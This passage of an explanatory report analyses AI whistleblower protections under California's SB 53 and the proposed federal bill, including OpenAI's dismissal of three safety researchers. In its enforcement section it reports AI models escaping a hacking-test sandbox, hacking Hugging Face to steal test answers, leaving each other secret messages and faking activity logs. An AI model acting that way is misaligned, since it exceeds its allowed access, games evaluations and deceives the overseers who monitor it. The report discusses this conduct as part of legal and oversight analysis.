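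Ruth may also be able to report a breach of law. If the model deceived the company outside a test designed to elicit deception, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company had to tell the state within 15 days. If it did not, she can report the failure to any government agency under Section 1102.5.

Victor is a product engineer. When the company releases the model, it publishes a statement that outside experts had already tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, as its framework requires. Victor knows that the tests began two weeks after the release. He is probably not a covered employee, but he doesn't need to be, because both the false statement and the breach of the framework would violate SB 53. The company might argue that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which would be a defence, but Victor could still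 be protected because he needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. He should ask a lawyer before attaching internal documents, because of the exception for trade secrets.

If the company's statements had all been true and Victor had only believed that the model could help build such a weapon, his position would be much weaker. He would have to persuade a court that a product engineer is a covered employee.

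**Dana is a red-teamer on contract**, paid by the company to attack the model and find its weaknesses. She sees the same behaviour as Ruth. SB 53 protects employees, and LawAI concludes that it does not cover contractors or outside evaluation firms. Dana could argue that she is really an employee if she works full-time for the company on a long contract. If a staffing agency employs her, she has another argument under Section 1102.5, which also applies to a "client employer", broadly a business that uses workers supplied by a labour contractor. That argument would help her only if she reported a breach of law, because SB 53's protection for reporting lawful dangers has no similar clause. Labenz, the outside tester whom OpenAI dropped in 2022 after he went to its board, was in much the same position as Dana, and SB 53 would not clearly have protected him.

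All three could also lack protection if they worked in London or Berlin, because, according to LawAI, these laws protect only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law.

### Which companies the law reaches

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun training one and intends to exceed that figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company doesn't have to release or announce the model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

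On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. By that count, xAI did not have to provide the anonymous channel at the time. The count may have missed companies whose training runs were secret.

LawAI's count left out Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A single model above the threshold of 10^26 operations would be enough to bring any of them under the law.

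Once a company has crossed the computing-power threshold, the whistleblower protections cover dangers from any of its general-purpose models, including those below it. The duties to publish frameworks and report incidents apply only to models above the threshold.

SB 53 creates no public list of frontier developers. OpenAI treats itself as one and told Fortune in February that it believed it was complying with the law. Employees at other companies can look for the notice of rights that frontier developers must either display at work or send to covered employees in writing each year. A notice is good evidence that the company considers itself bound by the law, but a missing one proves little, because the company may be breaking the rule or may not regard that employee as covered.

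These definitions may change. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the questions California still has to settle. The Assure Act, a bill proposed in December 2026, would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

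### The dispute over how much the law protects

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, announced amendments in July 2025 that expanded it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The Assembly amended it again on 5 September, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. But Wiener's transparency amendments expanded what ordinary employees could report, because they could report breaches of each new duty placed on their company.

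LawAI objects most strongly to the threshold for harm. It calls the figure of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The proposed federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. SB 53's rule on dangers would not protect a researcher who foresaw 49 deaths, and it might not protect one who foresaw hundreds of deaths at different times and places, because the harm must come from a single incident. LawAI also worries that people will stay silent because they cannot calculate the harm from a new kind of technology. The "reasonable cause" standard reduces this problem because insiders don't have to prove that 51 people would die, but they still have to judge whether the danger is roughly that large.

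LawAI also criticises SB 53 for not protecting whistleblowers' relatives, many of whom work in the same industry, but this criticism holds only for reports of dangers that break no law. Section 1102.5 already forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member made a report that the section protects.

Before SB 53, California's general whistleblower law covered only unlawful activity, and LawAI regards the new protection for reporting catastrophic risks as an important extension. It also sees some sense in limiting that protection to safety staff, because they are likely to make better-informed reports. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, in July 2026 that he still considered the law strong and had worked hard to produce a bill that Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

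The defence is convincing for someone like Ruth, who had almost no protection before, but it does little for Dana. Even Ruth's report might lead to no action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

### Use and enforcement in 2026

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test of their hacking ability. They reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

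Snow's conclusion is open to dispute. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that three of the four kinds of incident in the law's definition require harm that had not occurred, which left only deception of the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reported that a later investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to show, but it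 would still be hard to show that the incident demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the most difficult part of the definition.

An insider who had reported OpenAI for failing to notify the state might have been protected even if Snow was right, because Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The same report would be riskier now that a state official has publicly said that OpenAI had no duty to notify.

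Outside groups have accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least twice. In February, a watchdog group accused it over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An employee with inside knowledge of either matter could have reported it to the attorney general under Section 1102.5.

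The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. Whatever the legal basis of each claim, someone like Victor is well placed to report misconduct such as false statements about safety.

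It is hard to find out how often insiders have used the law, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and the attorney general does not have to publish anonymised figures about them until 2027.

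## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and a test of both laws

SB 53 leaves out contractors, people whose employment contracts fall under another state's law, and anyone who foresees a disaster too small to meet its threshold. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would cover all three groups. It would be the first federal law written for AI whistleblowers, but nobody can rely on it unless it becomes law.

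### What the federal bill would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would reach a small start-up, or a bank that builds its own models, as well as OpenAI. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
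- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The insider needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these descriptions. The report can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who seems to have the power to deal with the problem. The bill does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators as recipients. It also protects people who help a government investigation.

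A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury decide. The burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53. A worker who wins would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the worker into private arbitration first.

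The original bill covers contractors, as *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) noted in July 2026. A month later, another AIWI publication (Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) implied that it did not, saying that a later version strengthens the proposal by adding them. Dana, the red-teamer whom SB 53 does not cover, would therefore be protected under the original bill if the AI company paid her directly. If a staffing agency paid her, the agency would be her employer under the bill, and the AI company could probably end her assignment without violating it. Staff of independent evaluation firms would have the same problem.

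### The danger test compared with SB 53's

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that her company's chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common heart drug. She expects about 20 users to die over the next year. Her managers know about the fault and have decided not to fix it.

SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would not help her. Too few people would die, they would not die in a single incident, and bad medical advice is probably not among the kinds of harm the law lists. Section 1102.5 would help only if she had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking a law. The federal bill would probably protect her, because 20 likely deaths from a known fault are a substantial and specific danger, and the managers have done nothing about it.

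If the managers then add a warning in small print, the company could argue that it has responded appropriately and that the engineer therefore has nothing to report. For this reason, Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about a failure to respond. They call the condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to take years to settle what it means. They somewhat overstate the burden when they say that insiders would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, since an insider who was wrong about either could still be protected if the belief was reasonable.

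The condition may cause more trouble for early warnings, because an employee who tells a manager about a danger on the day she discovers it cannot yet point to any failure to respond. The sponsors seem to have wanted the condition, or at least noticed it, because *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, also describes the bill as protecting reports of "failures to respond".

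### The bill's course through Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). His five co-sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the companion House bill, H.R. 3460.

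Senator Chuck Grassley's office soon published a letter from 22 groups urging the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill. The signatories included Psst and The Signals Network, two of the organisations AIWI refers insiders to.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in mid-July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

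The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft on AI policy, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the stronger proposal and praise the draft only "to an extent".

All three were still proposals in August 2026, and there is no sign that any had become law by early December. The amendment's status is the least certain, because Congress often finishes the defence bill in the last weeks of the year. S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and supporters would have to introduce them again. An insider can check the current status of all three on Congress's website before making plans that depend on them.

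### The changes AIWI wants

In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published two sets of proposals. Gitau and colleagues suggest amendments to the federal bill. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes recommendations for any law that protects AI whistleblowers.

| Change | Proposed amendment to the federal bill | General recommendation |
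|---|---|---|
| Protect duty speech | No | Yes |
| Count equity when compensating a worker | Yes | Yes |
| Protect workers on visas | Yes | Yes |
| Fine companies a share of revenue | Yes, up to 1% | Yes, no figure given |
| Cover staff of outside evaluators | Yes | Yes |
| Cover breaches of state AI law | Yes | Yes |
| Presume retaliation within 90 days of a report | Yes | Yes |
| Protect some disclosures to the public | Yes | Yes |
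| Protect close relatives | No | Yes |

**Duty speech** is a report made as part of someone's ordinary job, such as a red-teamer's findings. Under SB 53, companies can argue that such reports are not protected. Ganz and Koch want laws to protect them expressly, which would rule out that argument. The federal bill does not mention duty speech. Its protection for "any lawful act" of giving information to a supervisor may cover it, but a court would have to decide. The amendments oddly leave duty speech out, even though much of a safety researcher's work is reporting risks.

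**Equity** matters because it makes up much of AI workers' pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. They think the bill probably allows workers to recover lost equity, but the case law is thin, and one California court has held that stock options are not wages. If half of a worker's pay is equity and a court counts only salary as back pay, doubling the back pay would only replace what the worker lost. The proposed amendment would explicitly count equity as part of back pay.

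**Visas** tie many foreign employees' right to stay in the United States to their jobs. Under the amendment, withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report would count as retaliation. A worker who made a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint was pending. The protection would begin before the worker had won, which is essential because the case could outlast the visa.

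Fines could reach 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million, compared with up to $10,000 under California's Section 1102.5. Gitau and colleagues also propose prison terms for individuals who retaliate deliberately.

### Objections to the bill

A company might fear that the bill would let employees give away its trade secrets. The bill limits this risk by protecting only lawful acts and by restricting outside reports to government bodies and members of Congress. But it has no rules on how those recipients must handle secrets, and a congressional office could leak them. The objection is stronger against AIWI's amendment on public disclosure, which would protect insiders who went public after official channels had failed, or because they reasonably believed that those channels would be futile or that serious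 danger was imminent. Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information but not trade secrets, and a company cannot recover a secret once it is public, even if the insider's fear proves wrong.

Another objection is that nobody can know in advance what counts as a "substantial and specific danger". Gitau and colleagues reply that the phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal government employees, and that courts have interpreted it for three decades. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This answers the objection well for familiar dangers such as the faulty drug advice, but less well for a new ability that a model has shown only in a laboratory, because judges have little experience of deciding when such a danger is specific enough.

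Protecting whistleblowers also does not ensure that anyone acts on their reports. Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive reports to have technical expertise in AI and deadlines for investigating. The federal bill provides for neither.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its models' July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

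OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and committed a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed what the information was.

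The researchers rejected this in a four-page open letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and other reports:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
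- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. In the letter, the researchers wrote that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

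Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later described suspicions that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. AIWI advises insiders to keep sensitive conversations on private devices, but this case suggests that a private phone may not keep them from an employer.

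Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. No reply from OpenAI, lawsuit by the researchers or official finding on the dismissals appears to be public, so nobody outside the company has tested either account.

### Would the laws protect them?

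All three were employees, so Section 1102.5 would cover them if California law governed their contracts. SB 53 probably protects Korbak and Balesni, because investigating a serious incident is part of managing the risk of another one. Wang's protection under SB 53 is less certain, because a programme manager on a safety team may not be responsible for assessing or addressing such risks. The federal bill would cover all three.

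The subject of their reports is harder to assess. In their letter, they urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. A general worry about monitoring would probably not qualify under any of these laws. Section 1102.5 would require reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken a law, for example by departing from its published safety framework. SB 53 would require a link to a catastrophic risk. The federal bill would cover a smaller danger, but only if the danger was specific and OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately.

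The choice of recipient could matter most.

| Recipient | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's own protection | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside members of the board | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| METR or Greenblatt | No | No | No |

It is uncertain whether these laws protect disclosures to board members, because they refer to people with authority over the employee or to others who work for the company, and an outside director may be neither. This could affect Balesni, who had dealt with board members as well as executives, according to the open letter as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The federal bill's protection for helping government investigations would not apply to METR's investigation, which was private and conducted at OpenAI's request. In September,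 the three had also used X to raise safety concerns or call for slower AI development, but neither California's laws nor the federal bill expressly protects public posts.

AIWI's proposed amendments would not clearly close this gap. The amendment on outside evaluators would protect METR's staff if they reported OpenAI, but not OpenAI's staff if they talked to METR. Protecting reports that employees make as part of their jobs would not be enough for Korbak either, because such a report would still have to go to a recipient the law recognised. The amendment on public disclosure might cover a warning to outside researchers, but only in an emergency or when official channels had failed or seemed futile.

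The remaining question is why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. If it was only for what they told METR or Greenblatt, these laws would probably not help them, even if they had spoken out of concern for safety. If they had also made protected reports to their managers, and those reports contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It would then need to identify the policies they broke and show that it enforced them against other staff. Wang, for example, could ask whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for opening an email by mistake. California also presumes retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a protected report, which could help any of the three who had made one after early July.

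The House Democrats' letter describes other warnings that fit the laws better. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could be released on time. The employees had reported the problem internally to people who could fix it, and the executives' reply looks like the failure to respond that the federal bill describes. Under SB 53, the employees would still have had to connect the poor monitoring to a catastrophic risk.

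### Koch's argument from the dismissals

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with the AI researcher Alex Turner and Amber Scorah of Psst, uses the dismissals to argue against voluntary regulation. In late September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Two days later, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, one of whom had been its contact with such an evaluator. Koch and his co-authors conclude that a company under a voluntary regime will share only what it wants to. They add that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks.

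The charge of hypocrisy depends on facts that are still disputed. OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, and a company can give evaluators access through agreed channels and punish staff who bypass them without contradicting itself. Wang's account of her own dismissal does not involve evaluators. But the case for outside oversight does not depend on whether the researchers are right. OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breaches and decided the punishment, and it has not published enough for anyone else to judge whether it acted fairly.
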